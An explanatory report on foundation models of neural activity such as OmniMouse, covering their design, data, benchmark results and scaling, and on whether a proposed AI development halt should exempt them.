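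*Fusion.* The latents pass through a stack of transformer layers (12 in OmniMouse-80M). In most layers, each position attends only to its neighbours in time, but in every sixth layer, each position can attend to every other. If the mask had included the film, its video tokens would have joined the sequence at this stage. Willeke and colleagues chose the masks so that the sequence always has 4,096 tokens, which lets the software prepare the network once and reuse it for every mask.

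*Decoding.* The decoder uses one query for each stretch of activity it predicts. A query combines the target neuron's identity vector with a time and contains no information about the neuron's activity. Each query covers five values, so the 30 values in a neuron's final second take six queries, or 18,432 queries for all 3,072 neurons. Each query draws information from the fused sequence through cross-attention, and a final layer turns the result into five numbers, giving 92,160 predictions in total.

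*Loss.* Training compares these predictions with the recording. For neural activity it uses the Poisson loss, the same r − y log r that Wang and colleagues used for their twin, averaged over neurons. For behaviour it uses the mean squared error (MSE), and the total is

loss = Poisson loss + 0.1 × MSE

The factor of 0.1 brings the behaviour term to about the same scale as the neural term. In this example the behaviour was visible, so only the Poisson term contributes to the loss. Training then adjusts the shared network and the identity vectors of the sampled neurons to reduce the loss slightly. The identity vectors of the other 4,904 neurons in the session don't change until a later sample includes those neurons. Willeke and colleagues repeated such steps at least 250,000 times for each model.

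A different mask would turn the same two seconds into a decoding exercise. The network could receive all 60 values for all 4,096 neurons, as 45,056 tokens, and have to produce the five behaviour traces, or 200 numbers. Without latents, each layer would compare about two billion pairs of tokens. With 4,096 latents, a layer compares at most about 17 million pairs.

In the forecasting example, the behaviour traces cover both seconds, including the one the network has to predict. Running and arousal affect the neurons, so part of what looks like forecasting comes from information about the future.

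### The recordings

The training data contain more than 150 billion neural tokens from 323 recording sessions in 73 mice. The mice watched natural images, clips from cinema and sports videos, and artificial patterns such as drifting stripes and moving dots. The data include both new and earlier recordings, among them those used for Wang and colleagues' twin and for the MICrONS project. More than 100 of the sessions come from just ten mice.

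The figure of 150 billion counts each raw reading of one neuron as a token, although the network processes tokens of ten values each. The total is large mainly because the microscope records thousands of neurons at once. It averages about 50,000 readings for each of the three million neurons, or between one and a little over two hours of recording. The whole collection therefore covers several hundred hours of recording from mice, much of it while they were shown the same kinds of stimuli.

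Published neuron counts differ. The paper by Willeke and colleagues gives more than 2.3 million, but their project page gives 3.1 million for the same 73 mice and 323 sessions. *OmniMouse-80M*, the download page from the Enigma Project, the Stanford-based effort behind the model, also gives 3.1 million. The size of the identity tables supports the larger figure, because they hold 779 million numbers at 256 per neuron, or about 3.04 million rows.

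The number of distinct cells is probably lower. Some scans imaged layers only five micrometres apart, so the same cell body could appear in several layers and count as several neurons. Researchers also scanned many animals more than once, so they could record the same cell again on another day. The smaller figure might exclude some of these duplicates or be an older total.

### Against specialised models

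To test the design separately from the amount of data, Willeke and colleagues trained a 5-million-parameter OmniMouse and four specialised models on the same eight sessions from eight mice. For activity, they compared OmniMouse with MtM, an earlier masking model from members of the NEDS team, and with a model by Finn Schmidt and colleagues that combines the film with a hidden estimate of the brain's state. For behaviour, they compared it with POYO+ and with CEBRA, which matches new activity to similar moments in the training data and uses the behaviour recorded then.

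The scores are *single-trial correlations*, which measure the correlation between predicted and recorded values on one presentation, without correcting for noise. They cannot be compared with the twin's score of 0.65, which is corrected for noise.

| Task | Best specialised model | OmniMouse, same data |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.12 (MtM) | 0.18 |
| Forecasting with the film | 0.18 (Schmidt) | 0.25 |
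| Population prediction | 0.07 (MtM) | 0.25 |
| Population prediction with the film | 0.16 (Schmidt) | 0.27 |
| Pupil position | 0.56 (POYO+) | 0.68 |
| Pupil size | 0.63 (POYO+) | 0.66 |
| Running speed | 0.51 (CEBRA) | 0.44 |

OmniMouse performed best in every comparison except running speed. Its margins over MtM probably overstate the advantage of its design. MtM did not receive the mouse's behaviour, as Willeke and colleagues point out, and its developers designed it for spikes recorded with electrodes, not for calcium imaging. Willeke and colleagues did tune MtM, and they ran more than 100 trials to tune POYO+, but they used the Schmidt model with its default settings.

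Even the better scores are low in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in a neuron's activity on a single trial. Noise keeps any model well short of 100%, but models with these scores are far from predicting in detail what a brain will do.

Sensorium, an outside benchmark, is a competition to predict activity in the visual cortex of mice on a test set that entrants could not train on. The 2022 edition used still images. OmniMouse-80M scored 0.37 on the main track, against 0.33 for the winner, and tied with the winner of the bonus track at 0.45. The 2023 edition used videos, and the winner scored 0.291. For the 2023 test, Willeke and colleagues froze OmniMouse-80M and fitted only new identity vectors for the mice. One copy scored 0.313, and an average of five copies scored 0.327.

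The 2023 bonus track tested kinds of stimuli that were missing from the competition's training data. The winner scored 0.221 there, and the average of the five frozen copies scored 0.288. Willeke and colleagues list a score of 0.30 for OmniMouse-80M in their summary table, but in their detailed results that score belongs to a much smaller version trained only to predict activity from film and behaviour.

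These wins do not seem to come from the large collection of recordings. When Willeke and colleagues trained the 5-million-parameter version from scratch on the competition's data alone, the average of five copies also scored 0.327 on the main track, and 0.293 on the bonus track. Pretraining raised a single copy's score from 0.295 to 0.313, but averaging removed the difference. OmniMouse also had the advantage of training across the boundaries between clips, which the earlier entrants could not do.

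### Electrodes in people

Brain implants pose a different version of the identity problem. The electrodes stay in the same person for years, but the signal each one picks up changes as the electrodes shift and the state of the body varies. A *decoder*, the software that turns neural activity into cursor movement, loses accuracy until the user recalibrates it. A network that had learned what stays constant despite these changes could spare users the recalibration.

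*A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues, 2025) describes NDT3, a transformer pretrained on 2,000 hours of spikes and movement data from more than 30 monkeys and six people. Each token covers a group of 32 electrode channels for 20 milliseconds, a compromise between NDT's single token for all neurons and POYO's token for each spike. Pretraining improved decoding on eight tasks. *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding* describes an encoder that helps turn brain activity into sentences. It was pretrained on data from several species and tasks, and it transferred to both attempted and imagined speech.

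Neuralink has far more recordings of people. The company said in a blog post on 1 October 2026 that participants in its clinical trial had streamed more than 50,000 hours of neural data over two years, according to The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*. The first participant contributed more than 9,000 of those hours. Most of this data is not labeled with what the person was trying to do, so Neuralink used self-supervised training, in which a network learns recurring patterns from the activity itself. The resulting encoders turn noisy signals into more stable vectors, which a decoder translates into cursor movements.

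All the results for this method come from Neuralink, and no outside group has confirmed them. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that participants had spent about 55 minutes a week on calibration, usually in daily sessions of about 10 minutes. With the new encoders, some needed only about 10 minutes a week. Some decoders stayed accurate for more than three weeks, and in one experiment a decoder still worked about 20 months after calibration. These are the best cases, and they do not show how much time a typical participant saves.

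Neuralink claimed a record for cursor control of 11.32 bits per second, up from 10.39. The measure combines how quickly and how accurately a person selects targets on a screen. The company said this is better than most able-bodied people manage, but Chip.pl warns against comparing the number with other results because laboratories use different tasks and formulas.

So far the company has trained its encoders on each participant's own recordings. These encoders handle changes within one brain over time, which is easier than finding what different brains have in common. Pooling data from many participants is still a goal.

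Neuralink reported one test of transferring a model between people. It froze 99% of the weights in participant P9's model and adapted the rest to participant P2. The adapted model decoded P2's signals better than P2's existing decoder did. If that held for most pairs of people, a new user might need very little calibration, but one successful pair doesn't show how often transfer would work.

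## Neuroscience tools or general learners: the two views

A neurologist could welcome Neuralink's transfer of a decoder from one person to another as a step towards better implants. Someone drafting a moratorium could answer that language models spread for much the same reason, since developers could cheaply adapt one pretrained network to many jobs.

A limited search found no moratorium proposal that names neural-activity models, and no commentary on how a moratorium should treat them. This section therefore assembles the opposing views from people who have each addressed part of the question. Neuroscientists have explained what the models are for, scholars of law and ethics have described how brain data could be used in AI, and advocates of a halt have explained what they would ban. The neuroscientists were discussing their research, so their statements are used here only as premises, and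 they did not take a position on a halt.

Among neuroscientists, Jonathan Cohen has come closest to giving policy advice. At a workshop of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, he suggested that legislators writing rules for AI may want to consider its unique relationship with neuroscience. His suggestion is a reason to examine the overlap between the two fields, but it is compatible with both views.

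### Why the models might count as tools

The simplest argument for permitting neural-activity models is that they do not make plans or hold a conversation, whether they encode, decode or forecast. Takuya Ito, a scientist at IBM Research, told IBM's *The brain in the machine* that he sees large AI models as a tool for understanding the brain, like a new imaging technology. He said they speed up the search for hypotheses, but scientists still have to verify the results in the laboratory.

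Andreas Tolias, the senior author of the study by Wang and colleagues, makes a similar case for digital twins in Stanford's *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, arguing that they allow many more experiments. A laboratory could also keep experimenting on a twin after the mouse has died, using what Stanford calls "essentially the same animal". Answering each question would then take fewer mice. It is harder to say whether neuroscience as a whole would use fewer, because Willeke and colleagues found that more recordings improve the models, and every recording comes from an animal with a window in its skull.

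The benefits for patients come mostly from a different branch of the field, which trains on EEG (electrical signals recorded from the scalp) and fMRI (scans that track blood flow in the brain). *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes BrainWave, a model pretrained on more than 40,000 hours of EEG and similar recordings from inside the skull, whereas a conventional seizure detector might train on about 80 hours. BrainWave needed only five examples to learn to detect early Alzheimer's disease. After its developers used data from a Czech hospital to adapt it for seizure detection, it also worked without further training at the Mayo Clinic in the United States, which has different equipment and patients.

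Needing so few examples matters most for rare conditions such as Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder that affects about one person in a million each year. Hanley and colleagues estimate that doctors might need ten years to collect the around 100 cases required to train a conventional detector for it.

Many of the clinical claims are still weak. According to *Large-Scale Foundation Models and AI Systems for Neuroscience* (2025), reports of accurate seizure prediction often rest on old recordings from a single site, and the reported markers of neurodegenerative disease are statistical associations in groups of research participants, not approved tests. But MIRI's proposed halt could last for decades, so it should be weighed against what these models might do for patients in 2040, which nobody knows, rather than what they do now.

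The last argument for the tools view appeals to people who hope that whole brain emulation (WBE) will offer a safe way out of a halt. Some researchers already connect foundation models of neural activity to WBE. Foresight Institute's *2024 WBE Workshop report* (2024) lists a talk by the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault called "From Foundation Models in Neuroscience to WBE".

This argument can backfire. MIRI lists connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, and brain-inspired AI among the fields that its agreement might later restrict if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The more neural-activity models contribute to emulation, the stronger the case for adding them to that list, so anyone who wants an exemption on these grounds also has to defend emulation.

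### The AlphaFold comparison

AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It uses attention, as language models do, and its developer, Google DeepMind, also builds some of the most capable general AI systems. Biologists around the world use AlphaFold, and its ability to predict protein structures has not led to unrelated abilities.

In one online exchange about brain emulation, a critic objected that a general pause on AI would also stop AlphaFold's successors. The person who had raised the idea agreed that such a pause would be unwise, and said that most people who want a pause mean only general-purpose language models above some capability level. MIRI would restrict more than language models because it expects AI methods to change. But it says that its research restrictions should be as narrow as possible, and it would permit and even encourage work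 on specific applications such as drug discovery, which should easily include a successor to AlphaFold.

If neural-activity models belong in the same class as AlphaFold, then AlphaFold answers several worries about them. It uses attention layers and expensive chips, its developers have colleagues who build chatbots, and it has been scaled up, but it has not become a general learner. Willeke and colleagues cite AlphaFold 3 as a sign that enlarging models and datasets together can bring major advances in science. That version could also predict how proteins fit together with other molecules, such as DNA, so the system became better and broader but stayed within biochemistry.

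The comparison between protein models and brain models is weakest on subject matter. The shape of a protein contains no information about how to reason. Animals and people reason through brain activity, so a model that predicted enough of it, in the right areas of the right species, would have to capture some of that reasoning. MIRI permits applied research only if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. A protein model plainly meets this condition, but the two sides disagree about whether a brain model does.

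Drafters therefore cannot settle the matter by comparing these models to AlphaFold, though the comparison does rule out arguments for restriction based only on shared methods.

### How much protection the output gives

Supporters of restriction have a good reply to the claim that these models only predict neural activity. Language models only predict the next token of a text, and this was already true when they could barely finish a paragraph. Current ones write software, so we can infer very little about what a network can do from what it predicts.

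Suppose a model could forecast activity in the areas of a person's brain that produce speech. Researchers already have decoders that turn such activity into sentences. If the model could forecast the person's response to a question accurately enough, a decoder could turn the forecast into an answer, and the person would no longer be needed. The forecasting model would still output only neural activity.

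No existing model is close to this. OmniMouse forecasts activity in the mouse visual cortex only one second ahead, and not very accurately. To run for longer, it would have to use its own forecasts as input, and its errors would accumulate. But it is harmless because its data are narrow and its predictions are modest in quality, and an exemption based only on the type of output would still cover a model with broader data and better predictions.

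### Why the models might count as general learners

People who want to restrict the models can point out that much of the machinery comes from general AI. Besides its video encoder, OmniMouse borrows two less visible components, which Willeke and colleagues credit to machine-learning research. Many language models use the first, rotary position embedding, to mark the order of tokens. Developers of image transformers introduced the second, register tokens, which are the latents that attend to the whole chunk.

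The training philosophy is borrowed too. In The Transmitter's *Accepting "the bitter lesson" and embracing the brain's complexity*, Eva Dyer and Blake Richards, who both worked on POYO, argue for training large models on vast amounts of neural data. Their title alludes to an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, who held that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. A neuroscientist who accepts this builds less knowledge about the brain into the network and relies more on data and compute, which leaves less to tie the method to neuroscience.

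Skills also move between the fields. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes neuroscientists adopting machine learning and its emphasis on prediction, while machine-learning researchers use neuroscience methods to explain their own networks. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, and would have inspectors track some of them, including people who now work in neighbouring fields. During a halt, a neuroscience laboratory that trains transformers would be an obvious place for such people to go, and it would have a lawful reason to own a large cluster of chips.

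It is unclear whether that would be bad. MIRI itself cites the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to employ Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work so that they would not spread what they knew. Brain modelling could do the same for AI researchers. It would also keep them in practice. A government that doubted the halt would last might see that as a danger or as insurance.

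Supporters of restriction can also quote the people who build these models. Willeke and colleagues write of possible "phase transitions" as datasets grow. Tolias, a coauthor of that paper, told Stanford that "the seed of intelligence is the ability to generalize robustly". Hanley and colleagues even call brain foundation models "general-purpose AI systems".

None of these people meant quite what an advocate of restriction needs. Willeke and colleagues wrote about new capabilities in neural modelling, which might mean transfer to other brain areas or species but need not mean programming. Tolias described a model that generalises from films to other things a mouse can see. Hanley and colleagues mean that one pretrained network can serve many uses of brain data, from diagnosing dementia to typing by thought. If legislators borrowed their phrase without defining it, the law could put a seizure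 detector in the same class as a chatbot.

The claim that some developers see brain data as their route to general AI has the least support. No builder of a neural-activity model appears to have said so in public. The closest evidence is that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, helped fund the study by Wang and colleagues and started the MICrONS programme (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks). IARPA hoped that studying the cortex would lead to better machine learning.

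Hanley and colleagues describe a newer line of research in which developers train AI systems so that their internal states resemble recorded human brain activity, in the hope of more robust reasoning. They expect this to make brain data a resource for training AI in general, and to give companies stronger reasons to collect it outside clinics and laboratories.

Some researchers welcome this exchange because they care about safety. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault and colleagues propose digital twins that include the body as well as the brain, which could speed up the "virtuous cycle" between neuroscience and AI. They hope that constraints from real brains will steer AI towards safe behaviour, but concede that this depends on assumptions that are hard to evaluate. Someone enforcing a halt would see the same cycle as a way for permitted research to improve forbidden systems, whatever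 the researchers' motives.

### The worry about relabelling

Even if every present neural-activity model is harmless, an exemption for them would give other developers a reason to describe their work as neuroscience.

Suppose a company wants to train a large general model on video, sound and text during a halt. It adds a few hundred hours of brain recordings, attaches a small output layer that predicts them, and applies for permission to train a brain model. The application would be accurate but incomplete, and it would look normal because genuine brain models can have the same outline. Meta's TRIBE v2, according to The Goan's *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*, predicts fMRI responses by feeding the output of pretrained video, audio and language networks into a transformer. An official who read only the description might struggle to tell the company's model from a genuine brain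 model.

MIRI also worries that if an agreement prohibited only machine learning, researchers might invent new kinds of AI that fall just outside the wording and keep racing towards superintelligence. It therefore defines AI very broadly, and admits that the definition may be too broad. This would close the gap, but it would also cover neural-activity models, which would be allowed only if they qualified as an application that MIRI would permit. Researchers who wanted to continue would then have a strong incentive to stretch the meaning of "application".

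The worry is a better reason to check what a model is trained on than to refuse exemptions. A company can easily change a label, but it can't easily produce as much neural data as language models need, and even the OmniMouse collection covers only several hundred hours. An inspector with access to the training data would soon notice a brain model that had learned mostly from web pages. Companies would face the same temptation with medical AI and self-driving cars, which MIRI is willing to exempt under supervision.

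A developer could evade a check on the data by taking an existing general model and training it further on brain recordings alone. Every recording would be genuine, but the model would already have general abilities. Officials would then have to find out whether the extra training had improved those abilities, which is much harder to check than the data.

### The best reply to the case for restriction

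Resemblance to frontier AI is too broad a test for restricting models of neural activity, though the case for restriction relies on it. Models that forecast the weather or steer a car can also share frontier AI's architecture, chips and engineers. A halt based on resemblance would cover them all, which MIRI says it does not want.

The better explanation of why language models became general is their data. They could learn to translate and to program because their training text contained translations and programs, along with arguments, recipes and court judgments. Recordings from the visual cortex of a mouse on a treadmill contain nothing comparable, and collecting a thousand times as many of them would not change that.

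The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* gives a further reason for doubt. Its example of real transfer between domains is a family of models that began in psychology, where they described how people make decisions, and later explained why single neurons in one brain area gradually raise their firing. The essay attributes this transfer to compression, which reduces many observations to a small idea that can be applied elsewhere. A network that has only memorised which inputs go with which outputs cannot transfer what it has learned in this way.

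This reply is strong for mice and weaker for people. Human volunteers can read, listen to speech and solve problems during brain recording, so their recordings are paired with language and reasoning. There are few such recordings now, and those from scanners are blurred. If they became plentiful and sharp, the reply would be much weaker, and supporters of the tools view would need a different one.

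Supporters of restriction could still argue that the possible harm justifies it. MIRI accepts that its agreement would forgo some beneficial AI, because it considers a catastrophe from superintelligence irreversible. On that reasoning, people could recover from wrongly banning a brain model but might not recover from wrongly permitting a general learner. This argument depends on how likely a neural-activity model is to become dangerous, and nobody appears to have published an estimate. The 10% chance of extinction that MIRI often mentions refers to advanced AI as a whole. If the chance for mouse models is one in a billion, the loss to science and medicine outweighs the risk.

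### Classifying by measurement

A third view is that a model's regulation should not depend on the field it comes from. On this view, officials should test what the model can do, permit it if its abilities stay within neuroscience, and restrict it if they don't. MIRI starts from the same premise and says it would prefer to limit training according to the abilities of the finished system.

A test of this kind has to separate the method from the trained network, and the trained weights are the more sensible target. A rule against any system whose method works well in other fields would ban transformers and much of AlphaFold, since researchers use attention everywhere. In OmniMouse, the weights to test would be those of the network that all sessions share, since the identity tables are useless for anything else. Evaluators could try the shared network on tasks unrelated to brains, then repeat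 the tests on larger versions to see whether any such ability grows.

Evaluators can't ask a network whose only output is neural activity to plan a cyberattack, as they could a chatbot. They would have to attach a small network to its internal states and train the small network on the task, which is how Zhang and colleagues discovered that NEDS had information about brain regions. A poor score could mean that the ability is missing or that the evaluators failed to draw it out, and a developer who wanted a permit would have no reason to help them try harder.

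Nobody can confidently predict what a new AI system will be able to do before it is trained, so MIRI falls back on limiting the amount of computation. It objects that testing a system after training is too late if the system turns out to be dangerous. MIRI also argues that once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control its use as well as its creation, which requires far more intrusive monitoring.

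The objection is somewhat weaker when the models are small and grow in steps. If officials tested each neural-activity model before they allowed a larger one, a general ability would have to appear very suddenly to escape notice. Supporters of testing can't rule out such a sudden jump, because language models gained some abilities that surprised their makers. They would also need to limit the size of each step, which would be a version of MIRI's compute limit.

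### Where the views part

Four factual and practical questions divide the positions, and an answer to any of them would move a reasonable person on either side.

- *Do the models scale?* Willeke and colleagues found that more data kept helping and that larger networks soon stopped helping, while earlier studies disagree with each other. If improvement means only better predictions of neurons, that favours permission. New abilities that nobody trained for would favour restriction.
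- *What do they learn?* In November 2026, Mineault and the neuroscientist Bing Brunton debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether models that predict brain activity can also explain it, and whether an explanation has to include the body, as The Transmitter reported. The answer puts supporters of the tools view in an awkward position. A model that had learned how a brain computes would be more valuable to science than one that had memorised its responses, and it would also be harder to exempt.
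- *Do they exchange parts with general AI?* Some brain models contain pretrained language or video networks. In the other direction, researchers have begun "brain-tuning" language models, which The Transmitter's *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* describes as aligning a model's internal representations with recorded brain activity. If such exchanges make general AI more capable, a permit for neuroscience is partly a permit for AI research.
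- *Can a workable rule separate them?* Officials would have to be able to apply it before training starts, to developers who have an interest in misleading them, without burying small laboratories in paperwork. If no such rule exists, drafters will have to permit the whole field or restrict the whole field, even if they know that some of its models are harmless and others are not.

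## Whether brain models improve with scale as language models do

Much of the evidence on scaling comes from OmniMouse, a model of the mouse visual cortex that Willeke and colleagues trained at five sizes and on five amounts of data. The model kept improving with more recordings, but making it larger stopped helping at about 100 million parameters. Language models have kept improving at thousands of times that size.

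### Scaling laws in language

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text. The loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, text or computing power, and each doubling cut it by about the same proportion. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined this result with a formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

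L is the model's loss on text it has not seen, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it trained on. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because even a perfect model could not always predict the next word.

Under this formula, a model is *data-limited* when B/D^β is much larger than A/N^α, because adding parameters then shrinks a term that is already small. It is *parameter-limited* when A/N^α is much the larger term. Suppose the data term is 0.30, the parameter term is 0.02, and both exponents are 0.3. Doubling either N or D then cuts its term by about 19%, so doubling the data would lower the loss by 0.056 and doubling the parameters by only 0.004.

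Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers with a fixed computing budget should increase parameters and text together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but trained on about a fifth as much text. So some of the largest language models of the time were also limited by data, and their developers fixed this by collecting more text.

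There is no reason to expect brain recordings to have the same scaling exponents as text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) used two properties of text to predict how fast language models improve with more data: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much extra context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Their predictions matched experiments on small models. If the exponents depend on the statistics of the data, researchers have to measure them separately for neural activity.

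### OmniMouse at five sizes

Willeke and colleagues trained five versions of their model on all 323 sessions and named them, from 1M to 300M, after the approximate size of their main stack of transformer layers. The whole shared network, which includes the video encoder and other parts, is somewhat larger. The researchers saved a copy of each version every 20,000 training steps, then trained each copy for another 10,000 steps with shrinking adjustments so that it could settle before being scored. This showed how accuracy grew with computing power without a new training run for every point on the curve.

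The scores are single-trial correlations on held-out recordings from the same seven mice. In the population tasks, the models received the activity of 256 other neurons as input.

| Version | Shared parameters | Forecasting | Forecasting with film | Population prediction | Population prediction with film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 6M | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 5M | 10M | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
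| 20M | 29M | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 80M | 115M | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 300M | 348M | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

The forecasting score rose by 0.07 between the 1M and 80M versions. The shared network doubled in size about 4.3 times over that range, so each doubling added 0.016 on average. More than half of the gain came between 1M and 5M. Between 80M and 300M, the network doubled another 1.6 times and the score did not change. Rounding could hide a gain of just under 0.01, so each of these later doublings added at most about 0.006.

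The other three columns show less clearly whether gains levelled off. Their scores rose by only 0.02 or 0.03 up to the 80M version, or 0.005 to 0.007 per doubling. Population prediction without the film then gained another 0.01 between 80M and 300M, about the same rate as before. The scores alone therefore show a clear levelling off only in forecasting, because the gains elsewhere were small all along. Stronger evidence comes from the loss on test data, which Willeke and colleagues report either flattened or got worse beyond 80M, a sign that the larger network had begun to fit quirks of its training data.

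Decoding behaviour from neural activity gained more from size:

| Version | Average | Pupil position | Pupil size | Running speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 5M | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 20M | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 80M | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 300M | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

In behaviour decoding, the average rose by 0.021 per doubling up to 80M parameters, then fell by 0.01. Willeke and colleagues note that the models were still improving when training stopped, so even the largest might have done better with longer training. They consider this task the most promising case for larger networks.

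### OmniMouse on 8 to 323 sessions

To vary the amount of data, Willeke and colleagues built collections of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 323 sessions, each containing all the smaller ones, and trained 5M, 20M and 80M versions on every collection. More sessions improved all three sizes on every task. The researchers published exact scores for the 5M version at 8 and 323 sessions, which are 5.3 doublings apart.

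| Task (5M version) | 8 sessions | 323 sessions | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.007 |
| Forecasting with film | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.013 |
| Population prediction | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.006 |
| Population prediction with film | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.015 |
| Behaviour, average | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.019 |

In the film tasks, doubling the data helped about two to three times as much as doubling the parameters. This comparison is rough because the 5M version was probably too small to make full use of the data. The larger models had no advantage on the smallest collections, but the gap between the 80M and 5M versions widened with more sessions.

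If larger networks perform better only when there is enough data to train them, the size at which performance plateaus should rise as the dataset grows. The plateau at 80 million parameters would then be specific to the dataset of 323 sessions from the mouse visual cortex, and a dataset ten times as large might support a much larger network.

The data experiment tested no collection between 64 and 323 sessions, so the claim that the 80M version kept improving beyond 100 sessions rests on a single data point. Three of the seven test mice also had repeated sessions, and the number of these sessions grew in proportion to the collection. Some of the apparent benefit of a larger dataset may therefore come from having more recordings of the test animals. The Sensorium results also suggest that the benefit may be smaller than it appears, since averaging several copies of the model removed the advantage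 of pretraining.

### What other groups found

Several groups have found that the variety of the recordings matters as much as the amount. In a 2025 study, Linxing Preston Jiang and colleagues examined how MtM, the masking model that served as a baseline for OmniMouse, scales, and questioned whether ordinary scaling laws apply to it. According to Willeke and colleagues' summary of the study, the benefits of adding data depended on how much the sessions differed. The NDT3 team, which trained its motor decoder on 2,000 hours of recordings, also concluded that variability in the data constrains scaling and that pretraining cannot fully overcome this variability.

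These studies used versions of the Neural Data Transformer, so the constraint might come partly from that model's design. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models transfer between animals, brain regions and tasks, also treats differences between sessions and subjects as critical to scaling. It includes quality checks on each recording so that researchers can study the effects of data quality and variety separately from those of quantity.

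*iBrain* (2026) covers the largest range of data, with a model pretrained on 500 to 7,160 hours of recordings, half of them spikes and half electrical signals from electrodes inside the skull. With more hours, the share of variation the model explained rose from 0.882 to 0.914 on one standard dataset of monkeys' arm movements and from 0.887 to 0.903 on another, though gains were smaller beyond 2,000 hours. The researchers suspect that recordings from the same subject and session are repetitive, so variety grows more slowly than the hours.

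Those gains look small partly because the scores were already close to 1. On the first dataset, 14 times as much data cut the unexplained share by 27%, from 0.118 to 0.086. Language models' gains also look small when measured this way, so it is hard to conclude from these numbers alone that brain models scale worse. On the second dataset, the unexplained share fell by only 14%.

Scaling also varies with the model and the task. *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* (2026) reports that one model did worse than most others when it had 10% or 25% of the subjects in a dataset, but quickly caught up as the number of subjects grew. A ranking of models at one dataset size may therefore not hold at another. The models' designs differed so much that the researchers could not separate the effect of size from that of architecture.

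#### Networks that start from pictures or text

Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, studied a different kind of scaling. They measured how well the internal values of more than 600 networks, trained on images and mostly without any brain data, predicted brain responses. The responses came from eight public datasets, recorded with electrodes in monkeys and with fMRI, EEG and MEG (which measures the brain's magnetic field from outside the head) in humans.

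For each network they picked the layer that best matched a brain area, fitted a linear map from that layer to the recordings, and corrected the resulting correlation for noise. They then fitted the scores with a version of the scaling law:

S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^−α

S is the score and X is the number of training images, the number of parameters or the amount of computing. E is the level at which the score stops rising, and the offset 10^λ lets the curve start flat for the smallest models. Scores rose with all three quantities and then levelled off in every type of recording. The gains from adding parameters levelled off sooner than the gains from adding images. Designs whose scores differed a lot after little training had similar scores after a lot of training.

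Adding more pictures eventually stopped helping, but adding more brain data kept helping. When Gokce and colleagues fitted the linear map to more pairs of images and brain responses, the score rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of the number of pairs. Their fitted curves for four of the datasets do not level off until they reach a perfect score of 1.0. That is a very long extrapolation, since the actual scores were between about 0.25 and 0.46. The curves for the largest fMRI dataset and one monkey dataset level off at about 0.8 and 0.9.

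They also trained the networks themselves on brain responses, while continuing to train them to recognise images. This kept improving the scores with no clear plateau, except on one noisy EEG dataset, but the improvements were small. One vision transformer's average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy at recognising images fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The other networks they tested also lost accuracy.

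In 2023, by contrast, Richard Antonello and colleagues found no plateau when they used increasingly large language models to predict fMRI scans of people listening to speech. Willeke and colleagues suggest that the limits may depend on the type of recording and the amount of data. The training material may also matter, because the language models learned from text, which covers far more than the natural images in the study by Gokce and colleagues. The brain areas recorded could matter too, because understanding speech involves much of the cortex, while the mouse recordings cover only vision.

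These findings differ partly because the studies scale different things. Studies that add more brain recordings nearly always find an improvement, though sometimes a small one. Studies that enlarge the network, or train it on more non-brain data, have mixed results on whether the improvement stops.

### Why larger networks stop helping

Willeke and colleagues conclude that OmniMouse is data-limited. This is the natural interpretation of their results, but other causes would produce the same plateau in performance.

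The scores might be close to the noise ceiling, the highest score any model could reach. If the film determines 10% of the variation in a neuron's single responses, a model that receives only the film cannot exceed a correlation of 0.32, the square root of 0.10. Willeke and colleagues did not correct for this, so a score of 0.34 could be close to the limit or far below it. The ceiling is higher when the model also receives the activity of other neurons, which carries information about moment-to-moment changes in the animal's state. Nobody has calculated the ceiling for these tasks.

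The data experiment is evidence against this explanation, though. The 80M version improved as its data grew from 64 to 323 sessions, and a model at its noise ceiling cannot improve with more data. Noise also cannot explain the plateau that Gokce and colleagues found, because their scores correct for it.

A second possible cause is a narrow range of stimuli, since mice in the OmniMouse collection saw similar sets of films, photographs and moving patterns. Willeke and colleagues noticed that the gap between the 20M and 80M versions grew faster in tasks without the film, and thought this might reflect a lack of visual variety. If a network had already learned all it could about vision from those films, more capacity would help it little.

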